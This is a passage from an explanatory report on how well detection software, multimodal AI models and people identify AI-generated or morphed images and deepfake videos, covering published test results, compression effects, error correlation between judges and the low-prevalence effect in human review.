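The July 2020 edition of *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that software examining a single photo generally missed more than 88 per cent of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The one exception was an algorithm from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5 per cent of the morphs made with a technique the university had developed.

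Five years later, the best single-photo software was much better, but the gap remained. According to a NIST release of August 2025, it could detect up to 100 per cent of morphs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate if it had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall to well below 40 per cent. A passport office does not know which software an applicant used, so it can expect the higher rate only if applicants happen to use programs whose morphs were in the detector's training data.

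Detection software is more consistent when it can compare the suspect photo with a trusted one. In the best cases, it caught between 72 and 90 per cent of morphs across all the morphing methods. Ngan and Grother explain that such software usually builds on face recognition and compares the identities in the two photos instead of looking for traces of blending. A morph contains part of another person's face whichever program made it. The office does need a trusted photo for the comparison, though.

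| Software tested by NIST | Morphs caught |
|---|---|
| Single photo, 2020, most algorithms | under 12% |
| Single photo, 2020, Bologna's algorithm on Bologna's morphs | 95% |
| Single photo, 2025, best case, familiar morphing software | up to 100% |
| Single photo, 2025, unfamiliar morphing software | can fall well below 40% |
| Two photos, 2025, best cases | 72–90% |

The 2020 figures and the 100 per cent figure are for a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. NIST did not state the false alarm rate for the two-photo range in its release. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, NIST's Mei Ngan told a workshop in May 2026 that one of the leading two-photo algorithms would catch roughly 72 per cent of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. That gives a d′ of about 2.9. The face comparison experts in Godage and colleagues'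 study had a d′ of about 1.2 with a trusted photo, although they judged different morphs.

The latest update listed on NIST's evaluation page, *FATE MORPH*, is dated 9 January 2026 and adds one algorithm, from the company secunet. The page's summary ranks algorithms by how many morphs they miss at a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. This setting would produce 30 false alarms per 10,000 genuine photos instead of 100, so the miss rates are not comparable with the older ones. In her May talk, Ngan said that NIST had added morphs from two diffusion-based methods, a newer type of generator, and that unfamiliar kinds of morph remained a challenge for single-photo software. She suggested running the best systems in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

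### When the generator is new

Outside passport photos, a detector has to handle images from dozens of generators, and the share it catches can vary widely between them. Liu and colleagues tested 11 detectors on images from 27 generators. The table shows the share of synthetic images caught by four of the stronger detectors, including MIRROR, which the team developed.

| Generator | DRCT | B-Free | DDA | MIRROR |
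|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 93% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 51% | 54% | 87% | 87% |
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | 20% | 24% | 23% | 64% |
| Nano Banana | 83% | 51% | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-Image | 3% | 18% | 63% | 92% |

DRCT caught more Nano Banana images than the other three detectors but almost none from GPT-Image. DDA caught most images from FLUX.1-dev but fewer than a quarter from FLUX.1-Krea-dev, a related model. An average over all 27 generators would hide both failures, which matter because a claimant uses only one generator.

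Consistent hit rates can also be misleading, because they don't measure how often a detector flags real photographs. UnivFD, an older detector, caught between 67 and 90 per cent of the images from each generator, but its average score over real and synthetic images on six standard collections was only 63 per cent. If it also caught about 80 per cent of the fakes in those collections, it must have flagged more than half of the real photographs.

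This problem also affects the paper's claim that MIRROR outperforms computer vision experts. Liu and colleagues describe MIRROR's score as balanced accuracy. But several detectors in the same table score close to zero, while even a detector that accepted every image would have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. The table therefore appears to give hit rates, which cannot show that MIRROR is more accurate than the experts without the matching false alarm rates.

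Gushchin and colleagues ran a broader test of 35 detectors on images from 42 generators. The detector RINE had an AUC of 0.97 on GenImage, an older collection that researchers often use. On high-quality images from newer generators, its AUC was 0.55, close to guessing. Retraining it on more than a million images from the new collection raised this to 0.85. Detection depended more on which generator made an image than on what the image showed. Averaged over 16 of the better detectors, AUC varied by about 0.31 between generators but by only 0.05 between types of content.

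Whether a generator was in the training data doesn't fully explain how easy its images are to detect. Playground v2.5, which the researchers had left out of the training data, was easier to detect than several generators they had included. Two newer generators that share a component with FLUX.1 were harder to detect than FLUX.1 itself. An operator therefore can't predict a detector's performance from a list of the generators in its training data, and has to test the detector on each new generator.

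Sometimes a detector still separates new synthetic images from real ones well, and only the threshold is wrong. After retraining, the detector DMID had an AUC of about 0.92 on images from one version of FLUX.1, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it caught only 35 per cent of them. Lowering the threshold would recover many of the misses, but it would have done little for RINE before retraining, because RINE's scores for real and synthetic images hardly differed.

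The real photographs used in training matter as well. *SSAFE* (2026) compares versions of a detector trained on different collections. All were tested on recent smartphone and website photographs and on images from 28 recent generators. Two of the versions had almost the same hit rate on Nano Banana images:

| Training collection | Nano Banana images caught | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
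| OpenFake | 99.0% | 70.3% |
| The developers' own selection of 10,000 images | 98.7% | 1.7% |

The first version has a d′ of about 1.8 and the second about 4.3, but a customer who tested the detector only on fakes would see no difference between them. The developers chose both the training and test images, so their result needs confirmation on photographs from an actual queue.

Detectors also have difficulty with receipts and screenshots. Classifiers mostly learn from natural pictures, where traces appear in texture and noise, but a receipt is mostly text and lines on a plain background. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test from two recent generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, that includes receipts, documents and web pages. Some of the images are real pictures in which the generator changed only a detail, so most of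 the original structure remains. Existing detectors did worse on the new images than on older collections. Zhang and colleagues report more stable results for their own detector, which also examines character edges, lines and alignment. As with MIRROR and SSAFE, the developers ran the test themselves.

An accuracy figure from a company that sells a detector deserves at least as much caution. It means little unless the company states the generators tested, the false alarm rate and the threshold. TruthScan's results in Deshmukh and colleagues' test, described earlier, show how much a detector's results depend on the threshold.

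### What compression and re-photographing do

Claim photos rarely reach a detector in their original form. Messaging apps shrink them, platforms compress them again, and some customers send a screenshot or a photo of a printed page. These changes are not necessarily dishonest, but they can erase the traces a detector relies on or add new ones that look suspicious.

*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison. Its RRDataset has 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic images, covering everyday life and six more serious subjects such as disasters, public health and work. The team sent every image through social media and messaging platforms two to six times. They also made a second set of copies by scanning or photographing prints and photographing screens and projections. Each image kept its original label, so a photo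 of a synthetic image on a screen still counted as synthetic.

Seventeen purpose-built detectors, ten multimodal models and 192 people judged the images. Each person saw either everyday pictures or the more serious subjects. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of synthetic images caught, and the second is the share of real images wrongly flagged.

| Judge | Original | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
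|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 94% / 4% | 93% / 5% | 64% / 4% |
| DIRE | 90% / 2% | 90% / 2% | 1% / 1% |
| SAFE | 98% / 12% | 1% / 1% | 2% / 1% |
| AIDE | 79% / 21% | 75% / 21% | 76% / 17% |
| GPT-4o | 96% / 7% | 79% / 10% | 69% / 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% / 5% | 71% / 4% | 62% / 15% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 72% / 2% | 52% / 3% | 46% / 3% |
| People, everyday pictures | 65% / 18% | 47% / 28% | 42% / 17% |
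| People, serious subjects | 46% / 16% | 23% / 21% | 29% / 35% |

SAFE caught more original fakes than any other judge, but it accepted almost every image that had been shared. Its false alarm rate also fell after sharing, from 12 per cent to 1 per cent, so a company that monitored only complaints from honest customers would think the detector had improved.

DIRE, which compares an image with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it, still worked after images were shared but not after they were re-photographed, perhaps because photographing a screen adds a real camera's noise to the synthetic picture. AIDE, which combines several kinds of evidence, performed almost the same in every condition. However, in every condition it also flagged about a fifth of the real pictures, which would be far too many for a queue with few fakes.

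DRCT-ConvB had the best overall accuracy, just under 90 per cent. The test favoured the purpose-built detectors because Li and colleagues had trained nearly all of them further on part of RRDataset. The multimodal models had no such training, yet GPT-4o outperformed 16 of the 17 detectors on the original images. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and most of the synthetic images came from generators of that period.

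People did worse than the best machines in every condition. After sharing, their d′ fell from about 1.3 to 0.5 on everyday pictures and from 0.9 to about zero on the serious subjects, where they could no longer tell real pictures from synthetic ones. Li and colleagues also asked participants which answer they preferred when unsure, and 70 per cent of the everyday group and 89 per cent of the serious-subject group said "AI-generated". In the first round, however, the two groups called only about 36 and 28 per cent of images synthetic, although half were. People's reports of their own suspicion are evidently a poor guide to how readily they call an image synthetic.

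After seeing a few labelled examples of original, shared and re-photographed images, people caught 66 per cent of the fakes among shared everyday pictures, up from 47 per cent, and their false alarms fell from 28 to 21 per cent. Practice may account for some of the gain, because there was no comparison group without examples. Telling GPT-4o to disregard the effects of sharing and re-photographing helped less, raising its accuracy on re-photographed images from 73 to 79 per cent.

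Gushchin and colleagues tested detectors on images from newer generators, altered with 35 kinds of processing, usually several in a row. On processed versions of their hardest images, the best purpose-built detector had an AUC of 0.55 without retraining and 0.75 with it. At a threshold of 0.5, repeated compression mainly made purpose-built detectors miss more fakes, while compression by neural networks mainly made them flag more real pictures. A multimodal model in the same comparison flagged more real and fake images after every type of processing. In Li and colleagues' test, however, GPT-4o missed more fakes after sharing and re-photographing. No single threshold adjustment would therefore suit every detector.

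Printing and scanning caused the same problem for morph detection in NIST's 2020 tests. Ngan and colleagues found that most single-photo algorithms flagged nearly all scanned passport photos, whether or not they were morphs. The professionals in Godage and colleagues' study also became more suspicious of scanned photos, but the effect was much smaller.

Image resolution can change the balance between false alarms and missed fakes. In NIST's 2020 tests, some algorithms at a fixed threshold raised fewer false alarms on high-resolution photos but missed more morphs. Gushchin and colleagues found a similar pattern in general images, where detectors missed many more fakes in the highest resolution groups but raised relatively few false alarms. Differences in what high-resolution pictures show may partly explain this. Still, a platform that changes its upload limit should remeasure its detector's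 errors, even if claimants and generators stay the same.

### Multimodal models and their own thresholds

A multimodal model does not need a training set of labelled fakes, so it depends less on one generator's traces, but nobody has set its threshold for the task. In the portrait study by Kim and colleagues, Anthropic's claude-opus-4.8 wrongly flagged 68 per cent of real portraits, while Meta's llama-4-maverick wrongly flagged fewer than 2 per cent but caught only 9 per cent of those made by ChatGPT. Results also varied between models from the same company. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4.6 treated real and synthetic portraits almost evenly and scored 23 points higher than claude-opus-4.8.

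The best models have nevertheless become very good at this task. In June 2026, the leading models only matched adults in their twenties and thirties. In July, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol overtook both age groups. In a small trial with maximum reasoning, it reached 94.3 per cent with no false alarms. People in their sixties averaged 65.9 per cent.

The claim in the paper's title that models have not overtaken people's "calibration" refers mainly to the models' criteria, not to the July leaders' stated confidence. An operator can partly correct a criterion by choosing a different threshold, but a weaker model's low discrimination is harder to fix.

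Good performance on portraits does not carry over to other images. On Kim and colleagues' portraits, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B had a d′ of 2.4, about the same as young adults. On Gushchin and colleagues' hard general images, its AUC was 0.73, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.9, and fell to 0.56 (a d′ of about 0.2) after the images were processed. Kim and colleagues first gave the model four labelled examples and Gushchin and colleagues gave it none, which may explain part of the drop. All the multimodal models Gushchin and colleagues tested had downloadable weights, so they reported no figures for gpt-5.6-sol or claude-fable-5.

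Reasoning can make a model worse at detecting AI-generated images. Gushchin and colleagues tested two smaller Qwen models with and without a reasoning mode, and both did worse with it. For the 8-billion-parameter version, AUC on unprocessed images fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

Operators can try to set a multimodal model's criterion in words. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) instructs gpt-5.6-luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, to treat calling a real image fake as no better or worse than calling a fake image real, and not to assume any proportion of fakes. The model must give a probability from 0 to 100 that the image is fake and answer "fake" at 50 or above. This amounts to asking for a neutral criterion. An insurer that considers one mistake worse than the other could change the wording, or keep it and move the cut-off.

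The effect of a prompt's wording has to be measured. In a small trial, Kim and colleagues told four models to answer like a typical person in their twenties or sixties, and the share of "AI" answers changed by at most 3.3 percentage points. Those instructions did not mention the consequences of errors, so stronger wording might have a larger effect.

Changing the labelled examples in the prompt had a much larger effect. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with different examples, about a quarter of images received a different verdict at least once in six runs. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 scored from 72 to 89 per cent. Claude-fable-5 was the most stable model, but 11 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once.

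Some detector errors are due to random variation. The steadiest models tested changed 1.5 to 2 per cent of their answers between two runs with identical prompts, while gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.4 changed 9 and 12 per cent. Two customers could therefore send equally genuine photographs and receive different decisions by chance. An operator can average several runs, at extra cost, but should at least report the range of scores when testing a model, not only the best score.

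Multimodal models also explain their answers, but when Kim and colleagues classified 3,738 explanations, they found that many simply matched the verdict. When models mentioned overly smooth skin, they were 24 points more accurate than usual on synthetic portraits but 78 points less accurate on real ones. A model that answers "fake" tends to call the skin too smooth, whether or not the portrait is synthetic. Specific details were still somewhat informative, since "fake" verdicts that mentioned smoothness were right 12 points more often than those that did not.

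The explanations almost never expressed doubt, whereas 49 per cent of human participants said they had relied partly on a feeling or intuition. A claims handler who reads that the skin or lighting looks unnatural should therefore check that feature in the image, and not count the explanation as evidence separate from the verdict.

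## Do people and detectors miss the same images?

A second judge helps only if it gets some images right that the first gets wrong. Suppose a person and a detector each miss 40 per cent of fakes. The detector adds nothing if they miss the same ones, but if their misses are unrelated, only 16 per cent of fakes (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, and at least one of them catches the other 84 per cent.

Error correlation shows where a pair of judges falls between these two cases. To calculate it, researchers mark each judge's answer on every image as right or wrong and correlate the two lists. The result, φ (phi), is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If the judges' miss rates are m₁ and m₂, and φ is their error correlation on fakes, the share of fakes that both miss is

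m₁m₂ + φ√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)]

The same formula works for false alarms on real photographs. The table applies it to two judges who each catch 60 per cent of fakes and have a 10 per cent false alarm rate. The operator flags any image that either judge calls fake.

| φ | Fakes both miss | Combined hit rate | Combined false alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 19% | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 77% | 16% | 1.7 |
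| 0.75 | 34% | 66% | 12% | 1.6 |
| 1 (same as one judge) | 40% | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

This rule adds false alarms along with hits unless the judges' errors are identical. Requiring both judges to label an image fake reduces both rates. If their errors are unrelated, false alarms fall to 1 per cent and hits to 36 per cent. Under either rule, a second judge whose errors closely match the first's barely improves d′.

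The effective number of judges, k / [1 + (k − 1)φ], is a useful summary for larger groups, where k is the actual number of judges and φ is the average correlation between pairs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families, which judged the logical relationship between pairs of sentences. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent.

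How much a second judge helps depends on ability as well as independence. In the bell-curve model, optimally combining two judges with independent evidence gives a d′ of √(d′₁² + d′₂²), so adding a judge with a d′ of 0.76 to one with 3.0 raises the combined d′ only to 3.1.

### Photographs from everyday disputes

Tan and colleagues measured error correlation on the kind of photographs that claimants submit. Their collection, SLED-1400, began with 200 real photographs from public datasets and web searches, 20 in each of ten categories, excluding staged pictures with ideal lighting. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six generators each made one image from each description. The researchers used the generators' output without selecting the most convincing results.

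The 136 participants had no forensic training and could not zoom in. They chose "unsure" 5.4 per cent of the time. The four multimodal models were GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B.

People correctly flagged 65.4 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.8 per cent of the real images. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.76 and a response bias (c) of −0.02, so they were weak at telling the images apart and leaned towards neither answer. The models caught between 32 and 58 per cent of the fakes and raised no false alarms. With the usual correction for perfect scores, their d′ ranged from 2.3 to 3.0 and their c from 1.3 to 1.6, which is a strong bias towards answering "real".

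| Generator | Caught by people | Caught by Gemini-3-Flash | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 28% | 15% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 35% | 20% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% | 14% | 6% |

People and models did worst on almost the same generators, which is one reason their errors overlap. Gemini-3-Pro caught only 7 per cent of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, a generator made by the same company. On the three hardest generators, people's hit rates were only 13 to 17 percentage points above their false alarm rate, even though they seemed to do much better than the models there.

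The type of evidence affected people and models differently. People rejected 51.3 per cent of real receipts and missed 29.1 per cent of fake ones. They were more trusting of photographs of damaged electronics, rejecting 31.2 per cent of real ones and missing 43.1 per cent of fakes. Their d′ was similar, at about 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics, but their criterion was −0.3 for receipts and 0.2 for electronics.

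Gemini-3-Flash did best on receipts, classifying 90 per cent of them correctly, which means it caught about 88 per cent of the fakes. On these figures, it would be a useful second check for a claims handler reviewing expenses. But the test included only 20 real receipts, so its actual false alarm rate on receipts could be as high as 14 per cent.

### How much do the errors overlap?

Tan and colleagues calculated correlations on 999 images that had at least one definite human answer and a definite answer from every model. The correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models and from 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model.

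All four models missed the same 38.8 per cent of the fakes, about four times the 9.9 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Gemini-3-Flash alone caught 57.8 per cent of the fakes, and running the other three models as well would raise that only to 61.2 per cent.

By Kohli's formula, the four models together are equivalent to 1.1 to 1.3 independent judges, and one person with one model is equivalent to about 1.5. The comparison is rough because the formula treats all judges as equally able.

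People and models also differ on other tasks, though less sharply. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between a model and committees of three people, compared with 0.60 between two models. It may be hard to make models differ more from each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes. In forecasting experiments, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested prompts that told models to correct for human errors or to reason differently from people. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation with human errors into a negative one.

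Tan and colleagues also found that the majority of people were right and the majority of models wrong on 18.8 per cent of images, while the reverse was true on 10.4 per cent. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent if their errors had been unrelated. An operator who always knew which majority to believe would therefore have been right on about 85 per cent of the images, though no operator knows this in practice.

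Many of the human rescues may have been luck. The models made no mistakes on real photographs, so every image that people rescued was a fake, and anyone who often answers "fake" will rescue some by chance. Judging by the rescue figures, the model majority was wrong on about 34 per cent of images. A person who labelled a random 35.8 per cent of images fake would therefore rescue about 12 per cent of the collection, roughly two-thirds as many as people actually rescued.

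Low correlation therefore does not make an untrained person a good second judge for every image. Suppose an operator flags an image when either Gemini-3-Flash or an average participant classifies it as fake, and the correlation between their errors on fakes is 0.3. The hit rate rises from 58 to about 78 per cent, but the false alarm rate rises from 0 to 36 per cent. Among 10,000 images with 100 fakes, the person adds about 20 correct flags and more than 3,500 wrong ones. Requiring both to classify an image as fake avoids the false alarms but catches only about 45 per cent of fakes, compared with 58 per cent for the model alone. The person is more useful if the operator sends only selected images for human review, or if the person has evidence the model lacks.

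### Burnt toast and creased receipts

One synthetic image in SLED-1400 showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced raw tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because the meal seemed implausible, reasoning that burnt food is inedible and nobody would serve it with good tomatoes. All four models called the image real, with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7. GPT-5.1 cited its natural-looking textures, lighting and small imperfections.

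People drew on intuition and everyday experience in roughly one in five of their written reasons, while the models almost never did. One person wrote that they had seen the same damage when doing laundry, and another questioned the price of a drink. GPT-5.1 used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of AI artefacts in 96 per cent of its reasons for calling images real, compared with 14 per cent for people.

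These reasons suggest what caused a verdict but don't prove it. A single language model sorted all of them into categories. Of the reasons people gave, 98 per cent were originally in Chinese, so shoppers elsewhere might rely on different experience. Close attention could also mislead people. Those who wrongly rejected real receipts pointed to creases, warping and uneven text, which are all normal on thermal paper.

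Newer models sometimes use knowledge of the world too. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a fake photograph of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi-K3 rejected it, citing both the sign's survival of the 2025 Los Angeles fires and flaws in the letters and flames. GPT-5.6-sol accepted it because the light and terrain looked right. If more models learn to check whether a scene makes sense, their errors may become more like people's.

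Purpose-built detectors also tend to rely on different parts of an image than people do. For *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to click on the parts of 52 synthetic pictures that looked artificial, and compared the clicks with maps of the areas that influenced trained detectors. When people clicked on a human figure, they mostly chose the face or hands. The researchers grouped the clicks by the reason people gave, such as strange lighting or impossible physics. The best matches between these groups and the detectors' maps scored only 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 would be identical.

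The overall match was closest for pictures without people, and most photographs of damaged goods have no people in them. People and detectors may therefore overlap more on claim photographs than on portraits. However, a person and a detector can examine the same area and reach different verdicts.

### How far can the dispute study be trusted?

The measured correlation between people and models is probably lower than the true one. Each synthetic image in the calculation had only about 1.6 human answers on average, so the human verdict often depended on who happened to see the image. This randomness, which affects models' verdicts much less, weakens any correlation. The study also treats people as a single group, so it does not show whether adding a second person would help more than adding a model.

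Participants also knew to look for fakes. A claims handler who isn't looking for fakes might accept more of them and reject fewer real photographs, which would make human errors more like the models' errors.

The models' perfect record on real photographs may also overstate their accuracy. A test with 200 real photographs cannot rule out a false alarm rate of about 1.5 per cent. The real pictures came from public sources, so some may have been in the models' training data. When Yu and colleagues tested eight newer general models on 638 real photographs, mostly from news sites, every model raised false alarms, at rates from 1.4 to 16.6 per cent.

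Tan and colleagues left purpose-built detectors out of their proposal for combining judges because the three they tested did so badly. UnivFD caught none of the 1,200 fakes, CNNDetect caught 1.2 per cent and a third detector caught 9.2 per cent. But UnivFD dates from 2023 and CNNDetect from 2020. All three also ran at the default threshold of 0.5, and a better threshold might have caught some of the fakes they missed.

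The test by Yu and colleagues is fairer to newer detectors, though it includes no human judges. Its 600 synthetic images had circulated online, mostly with claims about public events. The 24 detectors were ten purpose-built classifiers, six multimodal models trained for forensic work and eight general models. All eight general models missed the same 89 fakes. Given their individual hit rates, they would have shared only one or two misses if their errors had been independent. All ten classifiers missed the same 94 fakes, compared with about 23 expected by chance. Relative to chance, the general models' misses therefore overlapped much more than the classifiers' did.

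The two types can make nearly independent errors. Gemini-3.8-Flash, the most accurate model in the test, missed 240 fakes. The classifier B-Free caught 79 of those, or 33 per cent, close to the 36 per cent it caught of all the fakes. The correlation between the two systems' errors on fakes was only about 0.06.

Even so, combining Gemini and B-Free would bring only a modest gain. Flagging an image when either one called it fake would raise the hit rate from Gemini's 60 per cent to 73 per cent. The false alarm rate would rise from 1.6 per cent to between 3.1 and 4.7 per cent, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped. The pair's d′ would be between 2.3 and 2.5, about the same as Gemini's 2.4, because B-Free is much weaker and the rule ignores the strength of each one's evidence. If 1 per cent of images were fake, precision would fall from about 28 per cent to between 14 and 19 per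 cent.

Other pairs were no better on average. Across all 80 combinations of a classifier and a general model, hits typically rose by 9.4 points and false alarms by 9.0. Only 35 of the combinations had higher balanced accuracy than the general model alone.

At least three-quarters of the 24 detectors missed the same 37 per cent of the synthetic images. Small edits were a particular problem. In one case, somebody used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No detector both accepted the original and flagged the edit. In 17 of 20 such pairs of original and edited pictures, most detectors accepted both. An inspector could have settled the shopfront case by visiting, but a second detector would probably not have helped.

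### Why were the errors reversed in a study of videos?

On dispute photographs, the models missed fakes and people often rejected real images. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) found nearly the opposite in tests of 200 people and 95 detectors on two sets of videos. One set contained YouTube footage with clear, mostly frontal faces. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things, such as drinking from a mug, and the researchers used a free program to swap in other people's faces.

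Individual people were right on 74 per cent of the YouTube videos and 78 per cent of the home videos. The average detector scored 61 and 54 per cent. The researchers also combined the scores within each group, giving more weight to accurate judges. About six people had rated each video, while all 95 detectors had scored every one. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines hit rate and precision) imply roughly these error rates:

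| Combined judges | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, YouTube videos | 87% | 9% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Detectors, YouTube videos | 93% | 19% | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| People, home videos | 91% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Detectors, home videos | 85% | 64% | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The reversal comes mainly from the automated systems. The multimodal models were heavily biased towards answering "real" on dispute photographs, while the video detectors were biased towards "fake", especially on home recordings. People showed little bias in either study, though they were much better at telling real from fake in the videos than in the photographs.

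Postiglione and colleagues base their explanation of the reversal on a small number of confident errors, where a group's combined score was more than 0.7 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. People made 27 such errors, of which 22 were deepfakes they accepted. Detectors made eight, all on real videos. No video appeared in both lists, which the researchers take as evidence that the two groups' errors are independent. But with so few errors, two unrelated lists would share only about 0.1 videos on average, so the lack of overlap is only weak evidence of independence.

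Training is a likely reason for the detectors' false alarms. They were trained on established collections of mostly clear, frontal faces, while the home videos were darker and blurrier, with faces often turned away or partly hidden. Noise and colour balance affected the detectors' accuracy on these videos but had no clear effect on people's. A detector trained on few such videos may mistake ordinary noise for a sign of editing. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' better video detector, which flagged 86 per cent of real videos, seems to have failed in a similar way.

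The fakes also differed. A face-swapping program changes part of a real recording, and viewers had about 30 seconds of movement in which to notice a mismatch. The generators in SLED-1400 made entire still images, and the newest generators left few visible mistakes.

The three old classifiers tested on SLED-1400 accepted at least 97.5 per cent of the real photographs as genuine, but also nearly all the fakes. Purpose-built detectors therefore do not always lean towards calling images fake, nor do general models always lean towards calling them real. A classifier can miss fakes from unfamiliar generators and raise false alarms when real recordings contain unfamiliar noise.

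Combining people and detectors helped only where both were good. On the YouTube videos, people together scored 89.0 per cent and detectors 86.9, while averaging the two equally gave 94.1. On the home videos, people scored 92.8 per cent without the detectors and 92.4 with them. How the scores were combined mattered even more. Using the most suspicious score from any person or detector, instead of an average, cut accuracy to about 50 per cent on both sets, because almost every video was flagged by at least one of the 95 detectors.

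Averaging the scores of people and detectors produced no confident errors on either set, partly because averaging a very wrong score with a better one moves it towards the middle. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the combined score was still wrong on 5.9 per cent of the YouTube videos and 7.6 per cent of the home videos. People in this study judged without seeing the detectors' scores, and a reviewer who sees a detector's score first may repeat its mistakes.

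## What happens when fakes are rare and the queue is long?

In most of the tests described so far, at least half the images were fake and people judged them in one short session. A claims handler may open hundreds of genuine photographs between fakes. The earlier precision calculations assumed that hit and false alarm rates stay the same when fakes become rare, but experiments with other rare targets suggest that people's rates change greatly.

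People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made it widely known in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments found the same effect. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, but 40 per cent when one in ten did.

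The effect appears in experts' ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since people may also try harder when they know researchers are testing them.

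Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, measured false alarms as well as misses. Sixteen licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. They learned after each answer whether they were right. The drivers missed 18.2 per cent of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7 per cent when only 4 per cent did. Their false-alarm rate fell from 8.6 to 1.4 per cent. In a later experiment with different drivers, the miss rate was 56.9 per cent when 1 per cent of clips contained a hazard, although each person saw only five hazards in that condition.

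### Why do people miss rare targets?

The drivers could tell hazards from ordinary traffic about equally well whether hazards were common (d′ = 2.31) or rare (d′ = 2.53), and the difference could be due to chance. But their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99 when hazards were rare, so they needed much stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as a consistent finding of research on rare targets.

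When hazards are rare, a stricter criterion reduces the total number of mistakes. In 1,000 clips with 40 hazards, the drivers' error rates at 4 per cent prevalence would produce about 16 misses and 13 false alarms. Their error rates when hazards were common would produce about 7 misses and 83 false alarms. If both errors were equally bad, the best criterion at 4 per cent would be about 1.3, even stricter than the one the drivers used. The stricter criterion is harmful on the road because missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking for nothing. For an insurer, whether it is harmful depends on how much each type of error costs.

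People searching for a target within a larger picture may also stop looking too soon. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked students' eyes as they searched 24 letters for a rare T or O. Without help, the students missed 32 per cent of the targets. They never looked at the target in 17.8 per cent of the displays that had one, which explains more than half the misses. Incomplete search accounts for more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

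Checking a claim photograph probably involves both searching and deciding. In the fake photograph of a broken wing mirror described earlier, a reviewer has to notice the reflection and then judge whether it is wrong. A reviewer who stops searching early may never notice the reflection, and one who needs strong evidence before calling an image fake may notice it but let it pass.

Some misses are only hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people fall into a rhythm of answering "absent" and can catch many of their mistakes if allowed to correct them. An undo button may not achieve much, though it would cost a platform little. When Kosovicheva's team let drivers change each answer, the drivers still missed 34.1 per cent of rare hazards, compared with 18.0 per cent of common ones.

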